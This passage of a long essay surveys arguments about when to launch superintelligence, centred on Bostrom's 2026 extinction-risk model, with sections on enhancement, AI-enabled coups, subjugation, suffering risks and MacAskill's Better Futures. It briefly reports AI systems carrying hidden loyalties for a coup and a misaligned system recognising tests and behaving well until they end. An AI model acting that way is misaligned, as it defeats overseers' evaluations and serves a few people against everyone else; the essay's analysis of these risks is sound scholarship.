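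Nobody can make such officers yet, but AI could do much of their work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without the soldiers and civil servants that coups have always needed. They describe three dangers:

- The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
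- Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the army and other institutions then adopt.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design.

None of the plotters would need an implant or an edited gene. A president who commanded a million loyal AI workers would have most of the advantages of an enhanced elite without being enhanced himself, so restrictions on enhancing people would not stop him.

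### Spreading access

The obvious safeguard is to prevent any one group from getting too far ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the key parts of chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. It also urges people to agree on how to share power before an intelligence explosion begins, because those who gained the most power would have much less reason to agree afterwards.

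Sharing enhancements could reduce inequality. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, mention supporters who think enhancement may be morally required to level the playing field. Douglas gives the example of Jane, who can't afford the textbook her classmates use but can get a drug that improves her thinking. Taking it disadvantages her classmates, but they may only be losing an unfair lead. In practice, though, the rich usually get new technology first. *‘Beyond’ Human Enhancement* criticizes the debate for paying too little attention to developing countries.

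Late access to enhancement may not close the gap. Suppose two families invest the same sum, and enhancement lets one earn 10% a year while the other earns 4%. After thirty years the enhanced family has more than five times as much money. Enhancing the other family at that point would equalize the families' abilities but not their wealth.

Wide access also gives more people dangerous abilities. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that doing harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Most drivers could kill several people any day by steering into a crowd, but they hardly ever get the chance to save as many. If one person in a million would misuse the power to make a deadly virus, giving everyone that power would create about 8,000 potential mass murderers.

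Persson and Savulescu want researchers to look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, thinks only upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking are reliable. He also worries about freedom, but Persson and Savulescu reply that a morally enhanced person would be no less free than someone who is already virtuous. Even if they are right, the treatment would do little good unless dangerous people took it, and such people are unlikely to volunteer. A government that relied on it for safety would be tempted to make it compulsory, and would then be deciding what counts as good character.

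### Slowing down

Brennan proposes reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, about one per generation, with a democratic decision before each. No adult would change beyond recognition. Some improvements would have to come before birth or in early childhood, when a child doesn't yet have much of an identity to lose. If no moderate step were available, people would have to stop enhancing themselves. With a gain of 10% per generation, increasing an ability tenfold would take 25 generations, or around 750 years.

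Brennan admits that few of today's enthusiasts would like this, since they wouldn't live to benefit. The plan would also work only if everyone followed it. A country that moved faster could gain in a decade what others had planned to achieve over centuries, which is the problem that led Bostrom to propose a singleton. Because the changes would begin so early in life, the people who received them would have no say in the matter.

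Brennan also considers groups that refuse every enhancement, as the Amish avoid much modern technology. After enough generations, they would live beside radically enhanced people, and the mixed society Agar warns about would exist after all. Brennan would let such people catch up all at once if they wanted to, after a careful assessment like the one some countries require before voluntary euthanasia. He says they would be choosing to "psychologically euthanise" themselves.

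### The freedom to stay as one is

A right to remain unaugmented would have to guard against two pressures that Douglas describes, competition and legal compulsion. A nurse may be legally free to refuse an implant, but that freedom means little if every hospital prefers nurses who have one. Governments made primary schooling compulsory partly because they believed it would raise productivity, and an enhancement that raised productivity further would tempt them to make it compulsory too.

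A law protecting the nurse would have to ban forced surgery and also guarantee her an income that didn't depend on having the implant, courts and public offices she could use at her own speed, and a vote on laws she could understand. These guarantees would cost money and slow everyone else down. Enhanced people might pay willingly at first but later see the expense as a waste. They could promise beforehand never to repeal her rights, but such a promise would be a little like the advance directives that Lyreskog and McKeown discuss, in which people decide how doctors should treat them if they develop dementia. In both cases, people try to bind a later self whose outlook they can't foresee. A constitution that gave unaugmented people a veto over changes to their own rights would be safer than a promise, provided they also controlled enough of the courts and police to enforce it.

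Children make the right harder to define. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, but those children could still return to education as adults. A child whose parents refused enhancement for her might have no comparable second chance. If Brennan is right about the danger of a single large jump, that child would risk losing her identity if she joined the enhanced majority at thirty.

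## How much extinction risk a longer life could justify: Bostrom's 2026 model

All the posthuman lives described so far begin after people have survived the arrival of superintelligence. Trying to reach such a life could kill everyone, but people will also die if they never try, most of them within a few decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how high a risk of everyone dying the people alive today should accept, for their own sake, for a chance to live far longer. In his simplest model, they should accept a risk of up to 97%.

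Bostrom compares developing AI to heart surgery. A patient with badly blocked arteries has only a small chance of dying on any given day, but without an operation he will probably be dead within months. The operation might kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. Writers who want to stop AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, but a gambler who doesn't play is safe. Bostrom thinks humanity is more like the patient, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

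### Whose interests the model counts

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever anyone decides. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may never be born. Suppose a virus painlessly made everyone infertile, but everyone alive still lived a long and happy life. This could be the worst event in history on an impersonal view, because it would prevent all later generations, but nobody would have lost anything on a person-affecting view that looks only at well-being.

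Bostrom measures benefits mostly in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which health economists use to compare treatments. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in poor health as less, and a year no better than being dead as 0. Ten years at 0.7 are worth seven QALYs. Economists sometimes give negative scores to conditions that patients consider worse than death, but Bostrom's formula assumes that every score is positive.

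The choice of view has drawn most of the criticism. Bostrom is known for arguing that the far future matters enormously, and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was shocked to see him leave it out. Häggström calls the passage that sets this restriction a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then say he was only following one view to its conclusion. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks its implications are worth knowing because it may be part of a more plausible combination of views.

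That is a good reason to explore the view. But as Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out, the paper also makes unconditional claims, such as its conclusion that surgery is the appropriate analogy. Anyone who cares about later generations would judge an operation very differently if it might also kill all the patient's possible descendants.

### The basic calculation

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that if superintelligence went well, it would develop rejuvenation medicine, and everyone would then face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

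Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

At a 97% extinction risk, the remaining 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 people have now. The result depends heavily on curing ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

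Bostrom's general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Launching at once raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

- *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, which is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- *q*₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
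- *q*₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

Someone who faces the same chance of dying, *m*, every year can expect to live 1/*m* years, which gives her *q*/*m* expected QALYs. The formula divides the QALYs she can expect now by those she could expect after success, and subtracts the result from 1. If life after success were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise from 97% to 98.6%. If success added only 20 years, the same doubling would raise the limit from 33% to 67%.

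The formula uses average life expectancy, so it doesn't account for who gets the extra years. One LessWrong reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 billionaires received the treatments. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the tolerable risk would fall to about one in 80,000. If only half of humanity received them, the tolerable risk would still be 94%, and the other half would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

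Another reader described a case in which the deaths are certain, and killing 97% of people would let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is again 42 years, yet most people would find this monstrous. Bostrom answered that he meant to show only that taking a risk of up to 97% raises life expectancy on the model's assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing a risky technology is not, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives.

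But the certain version has one advantage over the gamble, since it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations therefore has a reason to consider a 97% chance of extinction even worse than the monstrous bargain.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Besides launching now or never, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, although some of them will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and the best time to launch is when the losses from waiting another year would equal the gains from that year's research.

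Suppose the risk is 50% and each year of research cuts it by a tenth. Waiting one more year raises the chance of a successful launch by five percentage points, but each person has a 2.5% chance of dying of something else first. Since the launch would fail half the time anyway, that risk lowers a person's chance of reaching the long life by only 1.25 points, so waiting is worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%. Another year of research would add about two points and ordinary deaths would subtract about two, so launching then is best in the model.

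By that time about a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died. Even so, waiting raises the average person's life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. The best delay varies with the starting risk and the speed of research:

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
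| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait isn't worthwhile if research is very fast, because little time is needed, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. If research made no progress, the best choice in the model would be to launch immediately, even at a risk of 95%.

All these figures assume that people keep dying at the present rate until the launch, though Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would change this. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, about as many would die during a fifty-year delay as would now die during a ten-year delay. A LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he estimates almost everything else. This is a serious gap, because Kurzweil expects medicine to defeat ageing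 by 2032, and if he is even roughly right, most people have little to gain from a dangerous launch before then. Bostrom expects slower progress because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach the whole world.

Other readers asked about cryonics, the freezing of people after death for later revival. If it works, people who die during a delay could still benefit from superintelligence once it arrives. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve enough of the brain, but hardly anyone uses them.

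### Discounting, better lives and caution

In the basic model, a year of life in the 34th century counts as much as next year. Many people value distant years less, and Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year, at which a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years about 18. For a choice between launching now and never launching, his formulas put the highest acceptable extinction risk at 44%, down from 97%, so the higher figure holds only for people who care almost as much about their distant future as about their present.

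If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the limit rises back to 72%. Further improvements have less and less effect on when to launch. Once the gain is large, people mainly need to maximise their chance of living to see it, and the best way to do that stays the same even if the gain is a thousand times larger. A big improvement in quality can even reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

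Bostrom also allows for extra years becoming less valuable as life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although the basic model values taking that gamble the same as declining it. Drawing on studies of how people value length of life, he raises the number of discounted QALYs to the power 0.74, so doubling them makes a life about 1.7 times as valuable. This lowers the limit to 61%.

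The table adds these changes one at a time, with research cutting the risk by 10% a year. The limits in the second column follow from Bostrom's formulas, and the delays are his own:

| Version of the model | Limit if the choice is now or never | Best delay at 20% risk | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
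| And life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And extra years worth less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The delays change less than the limits do. Even in the last and most cautious version, the launch after each of the three delays has roughly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. If research halved the risk each year, that chance would fall to about 4%.

People may be more cautious than the power of 0.74 implies, since nobody has experience of choosing between lifespans that are centuries long. Häggström suspects that ordinary people, asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

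### Old people, young people and the worst off

An average of 40 remaining years hides a conflict between the interests of old and young people. Suppose a grandmother has ten years left and her granddaughter has sixty, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best launch date for the grandmother is about four months away, when the risk would be about 48%, while the best date for the granddaughter is nearly thirteen years away, when it would be about 13%. Bostrom recognises that the grandmother might accept a longer delay out of love, but the granddaughter might also accept a shorter one, so he expects such feelings to roughly cancel out across the population.

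He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them would not survive a long delay. Giving their interests extra weight therefore favours an earlier launch.

This partly depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom would rather compare people's whole lifespans than the years they have lived so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30 unless they get the only dose of a drug that would let them live to 50. It seems implausible to him that the 10-year-old has a better claim just for having lived less so far. In rich countries, comparing whole lifespans tends to favour older people, because the young can expect decades of medical progress.

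A person might also think that a life is complete at about seventy and that later years add little, which would make the best delays much longer. Bostrom suspects that the idea appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation would remove. He cites the hospital patients in their eighties and nineties who refused to trade remaining time for better health.

The argument from priority has a weakness whichever of these views about lifespan is right. Poor people gain most from success only if they receive the treatments, and they are the least able to insist on getting them. If they were left out, they would have taken the greatest risk for other people's benefit.

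### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once developers have a superintelligent system that they haven't yet released. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and they could use it to help with the research. They would soon solve the easiest problems, though, and progress would slow again.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. A system that began with a 50% risk would be down to 35% after 0.3 years, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. The best time to launch in the model is at 1.3 years, because the risk then falls too slowly to justify the deaths that would occur during a longer wait.

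Bostrom also lets people choose how quickly to build the system. Suppose superintelligence would normally take another twenty years, with research reducing the risk by 5% a year until then. At a starting risk of 50%, the best plan would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums up this advice to build quickly and then proceed carefully as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

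The advice depends on the burst of progress in the harbour and on what tests can reveal, and Bostrom's rates are only illustrative. In another model, developers don't know the risk and test the system repeatedly. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone has an 80% chance of passing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly increases the risk, because developers launch sooner when the results look good.

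A misaligned system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Häggström points to growing evidence that AI systems are beginning to understand their own situation. He does so while criticising Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for assuming that a superhuman system would be obvious to everyone. If a system could recognise tests, passing a series of them would be weaker evidence of its safety than Bostrom's model assumes.

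Somebody also has to be able to pause. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, but he says that any lead today is a few months, less than the 1.3 years his scenario requires. If every developer has raced to the point where the pause would start, none is likely to have a longer lead. A longer pause would need an agreement, perhaps one in which the United States and China stopped large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify it.

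Bostrom lists many ways such pauses could go wrong. Research could move to secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. A temporary pause could become permanent, especially if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting. For these reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

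### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit, lead author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, objected on LessWrong that people alive today want things that QALYs leave out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Even a person-affecting view can count these wishes, because the people who have them already exist.

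Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but replied that concern for parents offsets concern for children, and that AI might explain the world better than anyone does now. He said the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. However, that wish is the most likely to change the result.

Another reader calculated how much longer people could delay if they would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for purely self-interested people is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to accept 1,008 years could wait eleven years, which would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%. If they were willing to give up half their life expectancy, they could wait at least 28 years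 in every case the reader calculated.

This is perhaps the most useful criticism of the paper, because it uses Bostrom's own model and changes only one assumption. Binder (2021) made a similar point earlier in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. He considered humanity as a whole and was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational, but he warned that selfish actors who valued their own survival would gamble on much worse odds.

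People disagree about how much anyone cares about posterity. One defender of Bostrom pointed to falling birth rates, rising carbon emissions, and a survey in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it plainly. Habryka replied that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe. Both can be right, since people may care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care enough to give up 112 years out of 1,120.

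Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Kulveit had raised a similar point, and Bostrom replied that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can help him make it. The comparison works less well when the decision affects the whole world, because people who refuse the risk are exposed to it anyway.

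### Halting AI and enhancing people first

Yudkowsky wants a much longer delay. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's central claim is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The book's online resources, which MIRI helped assemble, include a draft of the treaty.

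Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, but they suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. Augmentation would then come before superintelligence and make it safer, whereas Bostrom and Kurzweil mostly expect superintelligence to make augmentation possible.

Bostrom's model can estimate how such a plan would affect people alive today. Suppose the geniuses need thirty years to be born, grow up and solve the problem, and they reduce the risk to 5%. At the present death rate, 53% of people alive today would die before the launch. The average person could still expect about 650 years, and launching now would be better only if the present risk were below about 54%. At a risk of 99%, launching now would give the average person only 14 years. Anyone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares should therefore prefer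 to wait for the geniuses, even if they care only about themselves.

Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about facts as well as values. If the present risk is 50% and ordinary researchers can cut it by a tenth each year, waiting nine years gives 910 expected years of life, and the geniuses arrive too late to be worth waiting for. But if the risk is 99% and research cuts it by only 1% a year, even in Bostrom's basic model the best choice is to wait 35.5 years.

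The proposal would require the ban to hold for a generation while computers improved and the reasons for cheating grew. The geniuses would be a very small augmented minority with enormous influence over everyone's future, much like the elite that worried Vinge's reviewer, and their intelligence wouldn't guarantee that they were trustworthy. They would also be children designed by adults for a task they might not want to do.

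### Adding lasting subjugation

In Bostrom's model, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long and good life. One LessWrong reader objected that it could also leave most people in inescapable servitude, for example if a powerful few aligned the AI with their own wishes. Bostrom mentions AI-assisted coups and totalitarian control only among the dangers of a pause. He also writes that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. That possibility is reassuring only if the survivors would have lives worth living.

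The following calculation adds the missing outcome. It is not in Bostrom's paper. Let *s* be the probability that a launch leads to lasting subjugation, and let *q* be the quality of a subjugated year, on a scale where a good year counts as 1. If subjugated people also live for 1,400 years, launching is better than never launching if

(1 − *x* − *s*) × 1,400 + *s* × *q* × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97% − *s* × (1 − *q*).

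Suppose a subjugated year is as bad as a good year is good, so that *q* is −1. Each percentage point added to the chance of subjugation then lowers the tolerable risk of extinction by two points, because it replaces a good life with an equally bad one. A 5% chance of subjugation lowers the tolerable risk from 97% to about 87%, and a 30% chance lowers it to about 37%.

| Chance of subjugation | Limit if a subjugated year counts as 0 | As −1 | As −10 |
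|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 95% | 86% |
| 5% | 92% | 87% | 42% |
| 30% | 67% | 37% | Never launch |

The limits are lower if people discount the future. At 3% a year, with life after success no better than now, a 5% chance of subjugation at −1 reduces the limit from 44% to 34%. A chance above 22% rules out launching even if there is no risk of extinction. If life after success is twice as good as now, the limit is about 65% for a 5% chance of subjugation and about 27% for a 30% chance.

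The highest acceptable extinction risk depends heavily on how long subjugation would last. If it lasted only 40 years, even a 30% chance of it would leave the limit at about 66%. But rejuvenation medicine would also keep the victims and their rulers alive, so subjugation could last much longer. If people had a reliable way to stop existing, as Bostrom suggested for ems, few would stay for centuries in a condition worse than death, and the figures would be closer to the column for 0. Whether any subjugated life is worse than extinction, and so deserves a negative number, is a separate dispute.

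Nobody knows how likely lasting subjugation is. A second reader argued that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did everything better than people, and that even selfish rulers might provide for everyone if it cost them almost nothing. The first replied that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, which they can't do to a machine in the same way. The economic argument makes mass forced labour less likely, but it is less reassuring for people who would depend entirely on a ruler's generosity and could not resist if it ended.

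Subjugation also complicates the case for waiting, because research that makes AI obey its owners could reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of tyranny. Suppose there is a 30% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of subjugation, with life under subjugation given a quality of −1. The average person can expect 840 quality-adjusted years. Researchers then halve the risk of extinction, but in half of the cases where they prevent it, a small group uses the obedient AI to subjugate everyone else. The chance of success rises from 65% to 72.5%, but the chance of subjugation rises from 5% to 12.5%, so the average person can still expect 840 quality-adjusted years.

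## Whether a subjugated posthuman future is better or worse than extinction

A year of subjugation should get a negative score only if some ways of surviving are worse than extinction. Bostrom's life-expectancy model also leaves out everyone born later, although subjugation could last for millions of years and extinction would prevent all later lives, good or bad. Thinkers who count those lives rank the same futures very differently. Some see little difference between comfortable captivity and extinction, others see an enormous one, and a few would welcome human extinction if the right machines took over.

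### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm, while a fatal crash is personal and "terminal". Terminal harms include those that kill and those that permanently ruin a victim's chance of the life he hoped for. Bostrom therefore puts a life sentence in the same class as a fatal crash, and the permanent enslavement of a people in the same class as genocide.

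An existential risk is a terminal risk to humankind as a whole. If the worst happened, intelligent life from Earth would either die out or lose most of what it could have become, with no way of getting it back. Bostrom names four kinds of existential disaster:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly.
- In a crunch, humans live on but never become posthuman.
- In a shriek, posthumans arise, but their world is only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable.
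- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses nearly everything people value, as in Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios.

Many subjugating futures would be what Bostrom calls "shrieks". One of his examples is an upload who becomes superintelligent before anyone else and stops other people from uploading. Another is a small group that chooses the goals of the first superintelligence and rules the world through it. He thought shrieks had a substantial probability, and that it would be a mistake to put the chance of existential disaster of any kind below 25%.

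The four kinds belong together because each loses most of what the future could have held, but they needn't be equally bad. Suppose the best possible future scores 100 and extinction scores 0. A world in which one upload keeps a million contented dependants might score 1, and a world in which it torments them might score −50. Extinction and contented dependence are then almost the same loss, although the million dependants would be alive only in the second. Bostrom accepts that some shrieks would score below zero, since one upload's wishes might be "worse than worthless", but he calls the pleasant ones shrieks too.

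His scheme also depends on judgements that other people reject. He assumes being alive isn't worse than not existing, and says if Schopenhauer was right to think otherwise, voluntary extinction shouldn't count as a disaster. He also counts a crunch as a disaster even if everyone in it is healthy and content, so a world whose people chose to stay human for ever would count as a failure.

Which futures count as shrieks depends on what is desirable. Bostrom pointed out that if a desirable future must include most of the people alive now, even a smooth transition eighty years away would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He left that problem open in 2002. In his 2026 model, he explores what follows if only present people's interests count.

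### Two fates in one survey question

Surveys often combine extinction and subjugation in one question. The best-known example is a large survey of AI researchers that has run four times. The latest round was in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes its results as still to come, so the figures people quote are from 2023. That year, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

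Other researchers have since reused the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among people arriving at a Harvard event on the subject, who were probably more worried than most. In November, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) presented the answers of 241 AI models. The models were trained on human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk.

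Two people can give the same answer to the joint question and expect very different futures. Suppose Ana and Ben both say 10%, but Ana means a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, while Ben means the reverse. If a good future is worth 1, extinction 0, and a miserable disempowered future −10, Ana's expected future is worth 0.8. Ben's is worth 0, so he has no reason to prefer it to certain extinction. If disempowered people would instead be comfortable, and that future were worth 0.5, Ben's prospects would be slightly better than Ana's.

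"Disempowerment" could cover tortured ems, the pampered citizens of Banks's Culture, and people who deliberately handed the world to AI because they thought it would do better. Some respondents would consider the last case a success and leave it out of their 10%.

The newest expert survey avoids the problem by focusing on deaths, which can be counted. In May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance of AI causing a large number of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that they thought a major harmful event more likely than not by 2050. But estimates of deaths don't cover subjugation that keeps its victims alive.

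Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also faults the framing of the joint question, and describes a worry that speculative scenarios draw attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when another team let AI researchers describe their concerns in their own words, extinction was not their main worry. What researchers worry about most may differ from what they would consider worst.

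### When surviving would be worse

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argue that some futures would be worse than empty ones. They use the term "suffering risk", or s-risk, for the danger of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, and consider such risks comparable to extinction in severity and probability. A superintelligence might run vast numbers of programs with parts that feel pain, like the components Vinge imagined. It might simulate past civilisations in enough detail to recreate their misery, or fight wars that harm enormous numbers of minds. They add that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent such outcomes.

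If one in a million minds lived in torment in a future civilisation of a quadrillion, there would be a billion victims. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might still call that civilisation a great success. Suffering-focused thinkers give extra weight to suffering, often because the victims get nothing from other people's happiness. If they give it enough extra weight, they will judge the civilisation worse than extinction, even though nearly everyone in it is glad to be alive.

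Even people who weigh suffering and happiness equally would judge a future worse than extinction if most minds in it were in torment. Sotala and Gloor therefore present preventing s-risks as a common interest of people with many different values.

In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), Tobias Baumann distinguishes suffering that is a by-product from suffering that somebody wants to inflict. If an owner hurts em workers to raise output, their suffering is a by-product, and he would stop if contented workers earned him more. A tyrant who tortures copies of his enemies wants them to suffer, so making contented workers more profitable wouldn't help them.

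It is hard to decide how much extra weight suffering should get. On the strictest view, no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering, so painless extinction would be better than a wonderful world in which one person had a toothache. Hardly anyone accepts that. A moderate view avoids this conclusion by giving severe suffering a large but limited weight, but then the ranking of subjugation against extinction depends on a number that nobody knows how to choose. Suffering-focused writers generally reject attempts to cause extinction and prefer to reduce cruelty in the futures that avoid it, which people who weigh suffering differently can also support.

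Extinction also might not end the suffering. A superintelligence that killed everyone could still fill its computers with minds in pain, which would be worse than an empty universe or many kinds of subjugation. Anyone who says that extinction would be a relief therefore has to say what would exist afterwards.

Outsiders can also misjudge whether a life is worth living, as Bostrom's example of elderly hospital patients showed. But ems selected for clinging to life might not be reliable judges either.

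A suffering-focused view ranks futures by how much misery they contain, so subjugation matters only when it causes misery. Ines is happy under a company's absolute power, so her situation isn't an s-risk. On Pettit's view, she lacks something important that contentment can't replace, although even he might agree that her life is much better than no life. A free society with many wretched members could rank below Ines's world on the suffering-focused view and above it on Pettit's.

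### Why surviving may be the smaller problem

MacAskill worries more about a mediocre future. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that improving the futures in which people survive may matter as much as making survival more likely. *Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026) expresses this as the product of two numbers, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and how good the future would then be, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve.

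His illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as the best. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, a gain of two points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives two more optimistic estimates of survival, with the following results:

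| Chance of survival | Value of the future if people survive | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from reaching the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

The ratios compare complete solutions, which nobody can achieve. The gap is much narrower for small improvements. With the first row's figures, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.1 points of expected value, and one more point of quality adds 0.8. Work on survival is therefore better whenever the same effort raises survival by more than eight times as many points as it would raise quality.

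MacAskill has two further reasons for working on the quality of the future. First, a world that only just escapes extinction is likely to be badly coordinated, so saving it achieves less than the average value of surviving worlds suggests. If such worlds were worth 5% of the best instead of 10%, making survival certain would add only one point. Second, people have selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them and their families, but few have selfish reasons to improve life a million years from now. A future could also be far better than the present yet fall far short of what was possible without anyone noticing.

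He considers tractability the best argument against his view. The makers of a vaccine soon find out whether it works, but nobody will live to learn whether a law passed in 2027 made the distant future 12% as good as it could be instead of 10%. Someone also has to decide what "better" means, and a campaign to steer the far future could become a bid for lasting power by people with one set of values. Forethought responds by aiming for a "viatopia", where existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish, and people keep their options open while they work out what a good future would be. This seems right, although someone would also have to stop people who tried to close off those options.

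The essays focus on making good futures better and mostly set aside futures that are worse than nothing, though MacAskill says that some people may reasonably prioritize s-risks. Suppose we add such futures to his model, so that survival leads either to a decent future worth 15% of the best or to lasting misery as bad as the best future is good. With a 5% chance of misery, the average surviving future is worth 9.25% of the best. With a 13% chance, it is worth almost nothing. Above that, it is worse than extinction, so preventing extinction without changing those odds would make the expected future worse.

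Improving the futures that avoid extinction would help in either case, and the two schools would do much of the same work to achieve it. MacAskill recommends preventing a small group from gaining control, giving AI good values as well as obedience, and settling the rights of digital beings. Each of these would also reduce the chance of lasting misery.

### Replacing humanity on purpose

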